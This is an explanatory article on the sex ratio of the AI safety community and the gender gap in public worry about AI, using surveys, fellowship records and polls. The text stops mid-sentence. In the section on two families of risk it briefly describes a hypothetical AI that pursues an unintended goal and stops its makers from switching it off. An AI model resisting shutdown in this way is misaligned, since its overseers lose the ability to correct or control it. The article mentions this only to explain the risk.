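# The gender composition of the AI safety community and the gender gap in concern about AI

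## What it would mean for the sex ratio to bias the field

The AI safety community consists of the people who research, fund, organize or campaign on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most of them are men. In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the technology firm AE Studio counted almost nine men for every woman among alignment researchers, who do the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. In the general public, women tend to view AI more negatively than men do, as Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) found among Americans. Together, these facts raise the possibility that the community's makeup skewed its picture of what is dangerous about AI. Whether it did depends a good deal on what "bias" means and who counts as a member.

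### Who belongs to the community

The boundaries of AI safety are unclear. Sam Bowman, an AI researcher who wrote a newcomers' guide to the community before 2023, described its core project as keeping AI progress from ending in a catastrophe for civilization. He also warned that "AI safety" is a very vague label and that many projects carrying it have little to do with that aim. Philosophers still dispute what the field should include. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) compares a field that tries to reduce any harm from AI systems with one limited to catastrophic harm from future systems, and argues that the narrower field would exclude useful research and experts on present harms. A broad definition includes a different set of people, so adopting it could change the sex ratio before the field recruited anyone new.

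Two movements supplied much of the community's early membership. Effective altruists try to do the most good per unit of resources, and they turned to AI partly because they thought the world was neglecting possible global catastrophes. The rationalist community is a social circle devoted to careful reasoning, whose members often put explicit probabilities on everyday questions. One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the first to write about AI as a threat to humanity. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that these overlapping groups merged into one community, which sustains itself by recruiting members and producing knowledge through its own channels, such as web forums and career advice. But the two movements overlap only partly with the AI safety community. In an AE Studio survey, about 250 effective altruists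 who did not work on technical alignment rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. People can also work to prevent severe harm from AI without belonging to either movement.

AI ethics is a separate field, concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and transparency in the systems that companies and governments already use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety to philosophers such as Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and AI ethics to critical theory and the social study of science. They also found that over 80% of collaborations in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 stayed within one field.

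The wider field of AI research is much larger than the AI safety community, and its members have different concerns. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 published AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what worried them most about AI. About 3% named an existential risk, meaning a catastrophic or irreversible harm such as human extinction. Misuse, misinformation and lost jobs came up more often. A finding about AI researchers in general is therefore weak evidence about the AI safety community.

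### Two families of risk

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. In the standard example, a highly capable system pursues a goal its makers did not intend and stops them from switching it off, because it could not reach the goal if they did. Present-day harms are damage that AI already does, such as discrimination, sexual deepfakes, privacy loss and job loss. One example is a hiring program that learns from a company's past decisions and marks women down because the company seldom hired them.

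Some present-day harms from AI could become very large without any system escaping human control, so the two families of risk may not divide neatly into large, unlikely harms and small, certain ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the next five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for instance, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The experts gave inequality and unemployment a better than 10% chance of reaching that level, even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it.

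Still, the two families compete for money, talent and attention. Roytburg and Miller describe what they call the distraction argument, that a preoccupation with unlikely future disasters draws resources away from harms that people, often from marginalized groups, suffer now. The suspicion about the sex ratio adds that if the field has the balance wrong, the mix of men and women setting its priorities may be the cause.

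### Why would a mostly male field worry so much?

Research on risk perception has found, first in the United States, that white men on average rate many hazards as less risky than other people do, a pattern known as the white male effect. If men generally see less risk, a group made up mostly of men should worry less about AI than the public does. AI researchers as a whole roughly fit this prediction. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of them, 81% of respondents were men, and only 9% of all respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public.

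The AI safety community does not fit the idea that a mostly male field would be unworried about AI. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that 59 people at a February 2026 summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. AI researchers in general gave a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The summit figure probably overstates the community's average, since the organizers invited people who work on existential risk, and one critic guessed that the invited circle represents about 30% of the field's thinking. But even half that figure would be high for a group that is supposedly unworried.

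The likely answer is a selection effect, a difference that arises because the people who join a group are unlike the population they come from. People who think AI might end humanity have a reason to work on AI safety, and most people who disagree work on something else. Public talks sort people in the same way on a smaller scale. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard University event on the subject gave a median estimate of around 50% before it began, about ten times the median in the 2023 survey. The event's question was worded a little differently and was asked after two more years of AI progress, but such a large difference is hard to attribute to wording.

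A hypothetical town shows how the sex ratio could bias AI safety, and why a gender gap in the public's worry about AI doesn't necessarily exist within the field. The town has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, who each score their worry as 2, 5 or 9. Of the women, 300 choose 2, 500 choose 5 and 200 choose 9, which averages 4.9. Of the men, 500 choose 2, 400 choose 5 and 100 choose 9, which averages 3.9, one point lower than the women's average.

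Now some residents start a club to prevent an AI disaster. Only people who score 9 care enough to join, and the club finds its members through a programming course. Of the town's 100 very worried men, 36 took the course, as did 4 of its 200 very worried women. The club therefore has nine men for every woman, and all of them score 9, while the town averages 4.4. A group drawn by lot from the town with the same nine-to-one ratio would have averaged 4.0. In this example, having more men lowers the average by 0.4 points, but recruiting only very worried people raises it by 5.

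A gender gap in the general population may persist or even reverse within a selected group. Adams and Funk (2011), in *Beyond the Glass Ceiling*, surveyed directors and chief executives of Swedish listed companies and compared the directors with the population. Swedish women in general care more about security than men do, but female directors cared less about it than male directors and were slightly more willing to take risks. As in the population, though, female directors put more weight than their male counterparts on other people's welfare and less on power. Adams and Funk suggest that gaps might shrink at the top because women who dislike competition may stay away, male colleagues may promote women who think like them, and women may adapt once they arrive.

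The Swedish case suggests that selection into AI safety could remove some gender gaps in concern and leave others. Worry about extinction is close to an entry requirement for the field, so there is little reason to expect the public's gender gap on that question to carry over. A gap in worry about discrimination or deepfakes could persist, because people don't need to share those worries to join. Selection therefore explains how a mostly male community could worry more than the public about extinction, but the sex ratio could still bias the field by making it worry less about present-day harms than a mixed community would.

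### Noticing, judging and choosing remedies

People who say that the sex ratio biased the field may mean that it changed which risks people in the field noticed, how likely or severe they judged those risks to be, or which remedies they preferred. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, people in the field could identify every risk and judge each one sensibly but still choose the wrong remedies. Saeri and colleagues kept similar questions separate in their survey, which let them find that experts thought users and the public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, but that developers and governments had the most responsibility for dealing with them.

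All of these claims are also causal, since they imply that a field with more women, but otherwise the same, would have turned out differently. This is hard to establish because the sex ratio and the priorities may have a common cause. If the field recruited heavily from computer science and effective altruism, that could have made it both more male and more interested in extinction risk, without either causing the other.

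Publication records are limited evidence of which problems a field fails to notice. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 AI safety papers with 1,775 AI ethics papers. Words for racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition appeared almost exclusively in the ethics papers, while concerns about self-improving systems and collusion between AI agents appeared mostly in the safety papers. But the ethics papers came from two conferences on ethics and society, so some of the contrast comes from the choice of sample. Also, 40% of the safety papers referred to AI ethics, though very few engaged with it in any depth. Researchers who mention a neighboring field only briefly may have noticed its problems and left them to others.

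Better evidence that the sex ratio biases the field would be a danger that women in the field raised and men with the same training missed, or an open-ended question to which women gave answers that men didn't. If women and men gave much the same answers, the claim would be doubtful. O'Donovan and colleagues' open question is a useful model, although it went to AI researchers in general. In their survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named algorithmic bias as their greatest worry. That is a substantial difference in emphasis, but the men were clearly aware of the problem too.

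Researchers would have to ask women and men in comparable jobs about the same risk, in the same words, to learn whether the sex ratio changed how the field judges risks. A gap that persisted among people of similar role, seniority and background would support the claim, while one that disappeared would count against it. The direction of the gap also matters, because if women in the field gave higher odds of extinction than men, the shortage of women would have made the community understate extinction risk, which is the reverse of the usual complaint.

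Calling such a gap a bias is also a problem if the word means error, because nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Even if a survey showed that adding women would move the field's average estimate from, say, 25% to 20%, we would not know which number was closer to the truth. Estimates of present-day harms are easier to check, because researchers can count the victims of fraud and discrimination.

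A casual comparison of AI ethics and AI safety is most misleading about remedies. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's papers, only ethics researchers discussed bringing the people affected by a system into its design, while only safety researchers discussed tracing the circuits inside a model or monitoring the reasoning it writes out. People who fear different things need different tools, so this split need not reflect a male taste for engineering. Bowman's reasoning, which applies equally to women and men, is that American or European regulation can do a lot about most present-day harms but cannot solve a global catastrophic risk as long as a laboratory somewhere else keeps doing dangerous work.

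So the informative comparison is between women and men who agree about the risk. If they still favored different remedies, the sex ratio could plausibly have shaped the field's choices. Otherwise, the difference between the fields would need another explanation. The mostly male field also doesn't seem to have a settled preference for technical fixes. When leaders at the 2026 summit picked up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, and advocacy and policy ranked well ahead. Some may have thought that technical work already had enough resources.

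Each of these tests requires knowing who is a woman and who is a man, which researchers generally find out by asking. O'Donovan and colleagues let respondents describe themselves as male, female or non-binary, use their own words, or decline to answer. Forty of the 4,260 respondents (under 1%) identified as non-binary. In a group of forty, the margin of error around a result near 50% is about 15 points in either direction, far too large to detect a gap like the 4-point one between women and men on algorithmic bias. Pew's 2026 results on gender cover only men and women. At the rate O'Donovan and colleagues found, AE Studio's sample of roughly 125 alignment researchers would include about one non-binary person.

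## Counting women and men in the AI safety community

The share of women in the AI safety community ranges from 8% among mentors at a leading research fellowship to 31% among its applicants. Nobody keeps a list of the community's members, so the available numbers come from surveys that people chose to answer or from the records of particular programs.

### Alignment researchers

The ratio of almost nine men per woman among alignment researchers comes from a survey reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). Their firm, AE Studio, found nearly all of its roughly 125 respondents by posting on two forums, LessWrong for rationalists and the EA Forum for effective altruists. It promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. The respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment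 organization. Most were under 30.

A ratio of nine men per woman means that about 10% of the 125 respondents, 12 or 13 people, were women. A different sample of 125 researchers would have given a somewhat different share. The standard error measures this variation and equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of women and n is the number of respondents, so here it is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 125), or 2.7 percentage points. Adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives a 95% interval of 5% to 15%. The Wilson method, which works better for small shares, gives roughly 6% to 17%, so the survey is consistent with a true ratio of anywhere from about five to 16 men per woman.

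That interval assumes a random sample, which AE Studio did not have. Its use of LessWrong probably led it to undercount women. In the 2024 EA Survey of effective altruists, 24% of men and 11% of women said LessWrong was important in getting them involved in the movement. The gap was much smaller for the EA Forum, which 19% of men and 16% of women named.

MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety, called scholars, with established researchers as mentors. Its records show that women made up 8% of mentors and 20% of scholars in winter 2023–24. There were only 63 scholars, about 13 of them women, so three more women in place of men would have raised the scholars' figure to 25%.

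Women made up 18% of applicants for the same round (4.6 men per woman) and 28% of applicants for summer 2024 (2.6 men per woman). A ten-point rise in half a year is doubtful, especially since MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* omits the summer 2024 cohort on the ground that the program did not collect its demographics. For the next four cohorts, the analysis gives the gender of applicants and of those who met the mentors' standard. The table shows women's share of each group, with non-binary people included in the totals.

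| MATS cohort | Applicants who gave a gender | Women among them | Women among those who met the mentors' standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 517 | 24% | 30% (14 of 47) |
| 8.0 | 845 | 27% | 21% (12 of 56) |
| 9.0 | 700 | 29% | 31% (21 of 68) |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 1,373 | 31% | 28% (30 of 107) |

Women's share of applicants rose in every round. Their share of successful applicants fluctuated, as expected with groups this small, but every figure is well above the 10% in AE Studio's survey.

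Many applicants gave no gender. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, so the gender count leaves out 837 people. If only 20% of them were women, women would make up 27% of all applicants instead of 31%. The upward trend is a little more reliable than the share itself, because the proportion who gave no gender was broadly similar in all four cohorts, between 38% and 46%.

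### Effective altruists and rationalists

The two movements that supplied much of AI safety's early membership differ considerably in their share of women. In the EA Survey, women were 22.5% of respondents in 2014, 24.2% in 2015, 26.1% in 2017 and 29.8% in 2018. Their share has since stayed between 26% and 30%, and was 26.3% in 2024, when 2,078 people took part.

AE Studio's sample of about 250 effective altruists had two men per woman, or 33% women. Chance could explain much of the difference, since a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 6 points. The sample also left out technical alignment researchers, who are mostly men.

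The EA Survey also shows a higher share of women among people who joined the movement recently than among those who joined long ago. The movement may now recruit a higher share of women, or women may leave sooner. For example, 70 men and 30 women might join every year, with 10% of the remaining men and 20% of the remaining women leaving in each later year. After five years, about 41 of the men and 10 of the women from a given year would remain. Women would then make up 19% of that group and 30% of the newest recruits, even though recruitment had never changed.

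Comparing people who joined in the same year across successive surveys can help separate the two explanations. If women leave faster, each group should become more male over time. The 2022 survey team made this comparison and found no consistent sign of it, which favors recruitment as the explanation. But the overall share of women is no higher than it was in 2018, and it should have risen if the movement had been recruiting more women and keeping them. The surveys may be too noisy to settle the question, because a different mix of people answers each time.

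LessWrong's readership is more heavily male. In its community surveys, the share of respondents who were female by sex was 11.9% in 2014, 16.2% in 2016, 11.5% in 2022 and 10.7% in 2023. The 2016 survey included deliberate outreach to related blogs and groups, which may explain its higher figure. Counting by gender instead of sex also gives a higher figure. In the 2023 survey, 9.6% of respondents identified as cisgender women and 5.9% as transgender women, for a total of 15.5%.

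### AI research and AI companies

AI safety's gender imbalance is less unusual compared with the rest of AI. IMD's *Closing the AI Gender Gap* reports that women hold 18% of AI research positions, and UN Women's figure is 16%, according to Women Entrepreneurs Review's *UN Women Warns Gender Gap in AI is Hardwiring Bias into Tech* (2026). In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 81% of respondents were men, which is consistent with these estimates. Alignment research is therefore probably more male than AI research in general, but the two could be about the same, since the upper end of AE Studio's interval for women's share is 17%.

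Estimates of women's share of the whole AI workforce are higher and vary more. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 22%, while UN Women gives 30%. The sources presumably define AI jobs differently.

Safety organizations and government AI safety institutes do not appear to publish how many of their staff or leaders are women. The closest available figures are for AI companies, most of whose employees do not work on safety. A study of 140 of the best-funded private AI companies in California, reported by Fortune (2025), found that women held 15% of board seats and that more than 40% of the boards had no women. Abdulsalam and colleagues also cite 15% as women's share of senior executives in AI worldwide.

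Hiring data more closely reflect who builds AI systems. The Persistent reports that women were 26% of Americans hired into AI occupations in 2025, compared with half of those hired into other jobs. They were 18% of new hires with the title "Member of Technical Staff", which the leading AI labs give to many of their researchers and engineers. WomenTech Network, which traces these numbers to LinkedIn, cautions that they cover one year's recruits, not everyone in these jobs.

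### The supply of technical graduates

The simplest explanation for the imbalance is that alignment research hires from fields that are mostly male. Men are roughly 80% of people in software engineering and physics, and about 60% in mathematics. If alignment researchers were a random selection of AI researchers, about 18% would be women. AE Studio's sample falls 40 points short of an even split, and the supply of researchers would account for 32 of those points. Sampling error, recruitment through LessWrong or something particular to alignment could account for the other 8. The shortage of women in computer science begins long before people hear about AI safety, and these figures don't explain it.

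Supply explains the gap less well in the wider community. A person doesn't need to program to join effective altruism, yet nearly 70% of its members are men. This may be partly because fewer women have heard of it. In one survey of the public, about three men had heard of effective altruism for every two women. If men and women who had heard of it were equally likely to join, women would be 40% of the movement. Their actual share is about 14 points lower, and neither technical training nor awareness explains that difference.

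Selection by mentors does not seem to make the imbalance worse, at least at MATS. Across the four cohorts in the table, 7.8% of female applicants and 8.2% of male applicants met the mentors' standard, a difference that could easily be chance. In summer 2026 MATS replaced separate decisions by each mentor's group with a more centralized review that hid some information about applicants. If mentors had been marking women down, this change should have improved women's chances relative to men's. Instead, women went from doing slightly better than men in the three earlier cohorts (8.4% against 8.1%) to slightly worse (7.0% against 8.3%), though chance could explain both differences.

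Equal success rates do not rule out unfair selection, because the women who applied may have been better qualified than the men. But women made up less than a third of applicants, so most of the gender gap in MATS must arise before mentors review applications.

### Personal networks and forums

In the 2024 EA Survey, 25% of women had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, compared with 15% of men. Personal contact with members was also more often important in getting women involved (52% against 43%). This might not be expected, since members of a mostly male group may know mostly men, and recruiting through friends can then reproduce the group's sex ratio.

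Men were more likely to have arrived through rationalist writing. About 8% of men and 4% of women first heard of the movement on LessWrong, and 10% of men and 3% of women on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that many rationalists read. Multiplying the percentages for each route by the 1,318 men and 504 women in the survey gives a rough sex ratio. By this estimate, women made up about 39% of the people who arrived through a personal contact, 34% of those who arrived through the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, 15% of those who came through LessWrong, and 12% of those who came through Astral Codex Ten.

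Forums and blogs seem to explain the shortage of women better than friendship does. The movement's history also fits this explanation. LessWrong introduced 39% of respondents to effective altruism in the 2014 survey and fewer than 10% in 2024, and women's share of the movement is somewhat higher now than in 2014.

A less encouraging explanation for the same numbers could be that women who find the movement on their own tend not to stay, so those who remain are disproportionately women with a friend inside. The survey data can't be used to check this because they cover only people who stayed. The survey also covers effective altruists in general, and alignment researchers may depend more on rationalist forums than the average effective altruist does.

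### Culture and reports of harassment

In February 2023 TIME published an investigation in which seven women connected to effective altruism described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Much of it had allegedly happened in the San Francisco Bay Area, where members often work, live and socialize together. The women held the movement partly responsible, citing how male it was, its overlap with rationalist groups, and a polyamorous subculture in which men who controlled jobs sometimes pursued younger women. Several said the community's reaction had upset them as much as the misconduct. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who had written about her experience on the EA Forum, took the post down after hostile replies, one of which called it "net-negative for solving the problem."

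Some of the accounts concerned AI research directly. Sonia Joseph told TIME that in 2018, when she was 22 and starting her career in the field, a prominent man in AI with ties to effective altruism argued to her that sexual relationships between very young women and older men were a good way to pass on knowledge. She later moved away from the movement, partly because of how it treated women. The following month, another magazine reported similar allegations among rationalists. One woman recalled that her peers dismissed stories of misconduct as minor compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse.

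Julia Wise, who handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledged that harassment occurred but questioned whether the movement caused it. She had received roughly 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable remarks to serious allegations. She argued that nobody could say whether that rate was high, because the movement had no list of members. Her own conduct soon came into question because one of the women in the article had told her in 2021 about Owen Cotton-Barratt, a board member of a charity that oversaw the Centre. Wise apologized for not having handled the matter better.

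Cotton-Barratt resigned, and the charity's remaining directors, including Zabel, Beckstead and McCauley, announced an outside investigation by a law firm. The charity and its American sister organization, together known as EV, published the outcome the next year. Their boards concluded that Cotton-Barratt had caused substantial harm that was at least partly predictable, and barred him from membership of their shared workspaces. They also began to consult the complaints team and run independent background checks before appointing directors. Cotton-Barratt called the findings broadly accurate but disputed some details. Forum members then argued over the response. Some who knew him said he had been clumsy rather than predatory, and others replied that defending him in public would discourage women from coming forward.

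These reports are good evidence that some women had bad experiences and that at least one left partly because of them. They are much weaker evidence about the sex ratio, since we can't infer from the seven women in TIME's report how many others left or stayed away. The 2022 comparison of people who joined in the same year found no sign that women were leaving faster than men, but it predates the scandal and leaves out women who never joined because of the movement's reputation.

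Women's share of EA Survey respondents fell from 29.3% in 2022 to 26.3% in 2024. Women leaving after the reports could explain the drop, but it may owe as much to a change in who answered the survey. The number of respondents fell by about 40%, and about 15% of those in 2024 reached the survey through the blog Astral Codex Ten. The readers who join the movement from that blog are mostly men.

Unpleasant workplaces are also common in AI outside the safety community. Abdulsalam and colleagues surveyed 1,260 people who work in AI or study it, and found that underrepresented groups had worse experiences. They recruited heavily through associations for women and minorities, so the results cannot show how common these experiences are in AI as a whole. Even so, a hostile culture could explain part of the shortage of women in AI generally without explaining why alignment research has even fewer.

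A subtler cultural explanation is that people may misjudge what the community values. AE Studio found that effective altruists overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how highly their peers rate intelligence, and underestimated how much their peers value collaboration and people skills. Alignment researchers also overestimated how highly their peers rate intelligence, but by less. If the field seems open only to brilliant people, capable women who doubt that they qualify might be put off, but the survey did not test this.

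### Programs that recruit women

Athena, a mentoring program for women entering AI safety research, is the best documented attempt to change the field's gender ratio. Its founder, Claire Short, interviewed women in alignment and effective altruism and concluded that the field's culture could be unwelcoming. The first round matched 13 fellows with 12 mentors and included a week together in Oxford. Some participants went on to MATS or similar programs.

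When Short sought money for a second round, the alignment researcher Neel Nanda asked how much difference the first had made, since women who later joined MATS might have done so anyway. Short had not measured that. The closest evidence was the answers to a question about whether Athena would offer advantages or ways into the field that participants could not find elsewhere. Ten of the 12 who answered said yes, one said to some extent, and one thought other fellowships were just as good. Because the question was about what the program would do, the answers may reflect hopes more than results.

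Athena's rationale also drew criticism. Its announcement cited research on the benefits of all-female groups and of programs for women in science, but one reader objected that the two main studies had 7 and 74 participants and no control groups. Short replied that the program rested mainly on the interviews. Another reader thought the program needed no such research, since the field loses capable people's work if they stay away because they feel unwelcome, whether or not diverse teams do better research. That argument seems sound, but it still requires evidence that a program brings in people who would otherwise have stayed away. Athena later recruited for a ten-week remote program, advertised in *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*.

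Apart Research, an AI safety organization, ran a weekend research competition called Women in AI Safety in March 2025. More than 350 people attended worldwide, according to *Hackathon Women in AI Safety* by 42AI, which hosted the Paris site. 42AI's invitation, *Women in AI Safety Hackathon*, particularly encouraged women and other underrepresented groups to take part but did not limit the event to them, so the number of women is unclear. The number who later took up AI safety work is also unclear.

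Programs of this size could account for only a small part of the rise in women applying to MATS, from 126 in cohort 7.0 to 430 in summer 2026. Applications from men also grew, from 377 to 918, and much of the increase therefore reflects wider interest in the field. MATS could not tell whether women's share of applicants grew because of something the program did or because of a change in who wants to work on AI safety.

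## Measuring the gender gap in public concern about AI

Women in the general public are more negative about AI than men, but how much more depends on the question. In recent American polls, the gap between women's and men's answers is as wide as 18 percentage points on whether they feel positive about AI, and close to zero on whether they worry that AI will end the human race. The AI safety community formed largely around the worry about extinction, so the widest gaps are weak evidence of what more women would have brought to it.

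### General outlook

In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Women were a little more likely than men to expect a negative effect (43% versus 36%) and half as likely to expect a positive one (11% versus 22%).

In Pew's survey, women were 11 percentage points less likely than men to be optimistic about AI's effects. They were seven points more likely to be pessimistic, three points more likely to be unsure, and one point more likely to expect good and bad effects in equal measure. When Pew asked about AI's effect on people's own lives, women were 12 points less likely to be optimistic, six points more likely to be pessimistic, and six points more likely to be unsure. On that question, uncertainty accounts for as much of women's lower optimism as pessimism does.

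A journalist could accurately describe the gap on society as 7 points (in pessimism), 11 points (in optimism) or 18 points (in optimism minus pessimism, which is −14 for men and −32 for women). The 18-point figure is the sum of the other two gaps, so it does not mean that an extra 18% of women are worried. Even the 7-point gap is too large to put down to chance, because with about 2,500 people of each sex, sampling error alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 3 points.

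When Pew asked about the pace of AI, 68% of women and 58% of men said it was advancing too quickly. Hardly anyone said it was advancing too slowly, and more men than women were content with the current pace (23% against 14%). The question doesn't distinguish between possible reasons for thinking AI is moving too fast, such as concern about jobs, children's schoolwork or risks to humanity.

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll of 1,128 Americans, found an even wider gap in optimism. About 34% of men and 16% of women felt positive about AI, while 35% of men and 43% of women felt negative. Women were also more likely to say they didn't know whether AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks (22% versus 15%). Confidence may contribute to this, since 68% of men but only 44% of women said they understood the issues surrounding AI at least a fair amount.

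British polling shows much the same pattern. *AI and the Future of Work* (King's College London, 2026) asked 2,000 people in April whether AI was positive for humanity. 18% of women agreed and 44% disagreed, compared with 30% and 35% of men. The gap was again wider in optimism (12 points) than in pessimism (9 points), and the same was true when the question was about the United Kingdom or the respondent's own life.

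In a separate sample of 1,000 British university students, 52% of men and 39% of women thought AI was positive for humanity, so the gap persisted among young, educated people. But the female students were considerably more optimistic than men in the general public. A community that recruits heavily from universities could therefore have a more favorable view of AI than the public, whatever its sex ratio.

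Parents are an exception to the pattern. When King's College London asked parents of children under 30 how AI might affect their children's careers, 56% of mothers and 43% of fathers were worried, while 9% of mothers and 22% of fathers were excited, a gap of 13 points in each case. Perhaps mothers are less likely to give a neutral answer when the question is concrete and about someone they love, although a single question can't establish that.

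Some of the widest gaps concern the economy. *The Gender Trust Gap in AI* (George and Manalese, 2025) reports a survey of Californians in which 36% of men and 18% of women thought AI would improve the state's economy. Men were also more likely to think AI would help them as informed voters and citizens (41% vs. 25%). On nearly every question about work and the economy, more women than men said they didn't know, so women's lower optimism partly reflects the lack of a settled opinion.

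These differences predate today's chatbots. *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of a 2019 report from the research group GovAI, describes a survey in which 35% of American women supported developing AI, compared with 41% of all respondents, which implies a figure of around 47% for men. Men were still more likely to support it after the analysts controlled for education, income, programming experience and other characteristics. The chapter also cites a 2017 poll in which 44% of American women and 30% of American men considered AI unsafe.

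There is less evidence from outside the United States and Britain. The same chapter cites a 2017 survey of European Union countries in which 54% of women and 67% of men viewed AI positively. That 13-point gap is similar to the recent American and British gaps in optimism, but few people had used anything like a modern AI system in 2017. The gap may also be different in countries such as India or Nigeria.

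Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. This 15-point rise is about twice the gap between women and men in expecting AI to harm society. The date of a poll can therefore matter more than the sex of its respondents, and comparing women in one year with men in another would be misleading.

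One study, described in PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*, suggests that women are less optimistic about AI because they are more averse to risk than men and more exposed to AI's harms.

### Specific harms

People can answer a general question about AI based on their mood, so it helps to ask about particular harms too. *Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Grutzik, 2025) analyzed an October 2025 poll of 803 Maryland adults, which asked those who had heard at least a little about AI about seven concerns. The size of the gender gap varied by concern, which would be unexpected if women were simply more pessimistic about AI. The table shows the share of respondents who were "very" concerned.

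| Concern | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replacing human jobs | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Education and critical thinking | 72% | 56% | 16 |
| Environmental impact of data centers | 63% | 51% | 12 |
| Facial recognition in law enforcement | 54% | 43% | 11 |
| Decline in personal connections | 57% | 55% | 2 |
| Identity theft or impersonation | 84% | 82% | 2 |
| Misinformation and propaganda | 84% | 87% | −3 |

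Men and women were almost equally concerned about the two dangers that worried people most. This may be partly because so many people were very concerned that there was little room for women to be more so. That doesn't explain the equally small gap in concern about the decline in personal connections, since more than 40% of each sex was not very concerned about it.

Another poll suggests that the gender gap in concern is larger for personal connections than for jobs. YouGov's *AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,099 Americans that ended on April 2 of that year. Women were more likely than men to be very concerned about both issues, by 10 points for a decline in face-to-face contact and by only 6 points for the replacement of jobs.

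Sampling error can explain much of this disagreement. A poll's published margin of error applies to the whole sample, but a gender gap compares two halves of it. If *m* is the margin for the whole sample, each half has a margin of about √2 × *m*, and the difference between them has a margin of about 2 × *m*. Maryland's published margin of 3.5 points therefore becomes about 7 points for a gender gap. The top four gaps in the table exceed their margins of error, while the other three are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

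The YouGov poll has a larger margin of error because it showed each respondent only 10 of 15 possible harms. About 730 people rated each harm, so the margin on a gender gap is roughly 9 points after allowing for weighting. The gap on jobs could therefore be anywhere from −3 to 15 points in that poll, and from 10 to 24 points in the Maryland poll. These ranges overlap, so the polls may not disagree. Results for smaller subgroups in a sample of this size, such as women under 30, would be too noisy to use.

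The same poll also shows how much the measured gender gap depends on which answers count as concern. The next table covers eight of the harms, plus extinction, which the poll asked the full sample about in a separate question. The right-hand columns combine "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned" answers.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned: women | Men | Gap | Very or somewhat concerned: women | Men | Gap |
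|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on technology | 54% | 43% | 11 | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| Less face-to-face contact | 52% | 42% | 10 | 80% | 77% | 3 |
| Worse mental health | 48% | 38% | 10 | 73% | 71% | 2 |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 41% | 33% | 8 | 66% | 64% | 2 |
| Replacement of jobs | 48% | 42% | 6 | 79% | 73% | 6 |
| End of the human race | 20% | 16% | 4 | 46% | 45% | 1 |
| Power of technology companies | 48% | 45% | 3 | 74% | 74% | 0 |
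| Harmful weapons | 45% | 43% | 2 | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Crime | 40% | 38% | 2 | 69% | 68% | 1 |

On the broader measure, all the gaps are small, and most are 3 points or less. Women and men mostly worry about the same things, but women more often choose the strongest answer. Many gaps in this table are too small to trust individually, but men are not more concerned than women in any row. That consistency is some evidence of a modest gap, although the rows are not independent tests because the same people answered many of the questions.

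*What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a similar result. In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). People who worried about one harm tended to worry about the others. Women were slightly more concerned overall, but gender was a weak predictor of how worried a person was. Together with politics, age, income and the other traits in the model, it explained only 8% of the variation between people.

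Only two of the 16 concerns, autonomous weapons and AI-driven inequality, had a link to gender strong enough for Travis M. to report. Each had a correlation of 0.17 with gender, which means that gender accounts for about 3% of the variation in concern (0.17 squared). Bias and discrimination had no reported link to gender, even though people might most expect women to emphasize this harm. Conservatives were slightly less concerned about it than progressives.

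### Extinction

Women do not appear to be much more worried than men about extinction in particular. In the most direct recent test, YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth," and 46% of women and 45% of men were at least somewhat concerned (see table above). The margin of error on that gap is nearly 8 points, so the true difference could be moderate in either direction, but there is no sign of the double-digit gaps seen in questions about optimism.

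More women than men were unsure (20% versus 16%). Among the rest, 57% of women and 53% of men were at least somewhat concerned. Excluding unsure respondents makes the gap a little larger, but it is still well within the margin of error.

The contrast is sharper in YouGov's August 2025 poll, which
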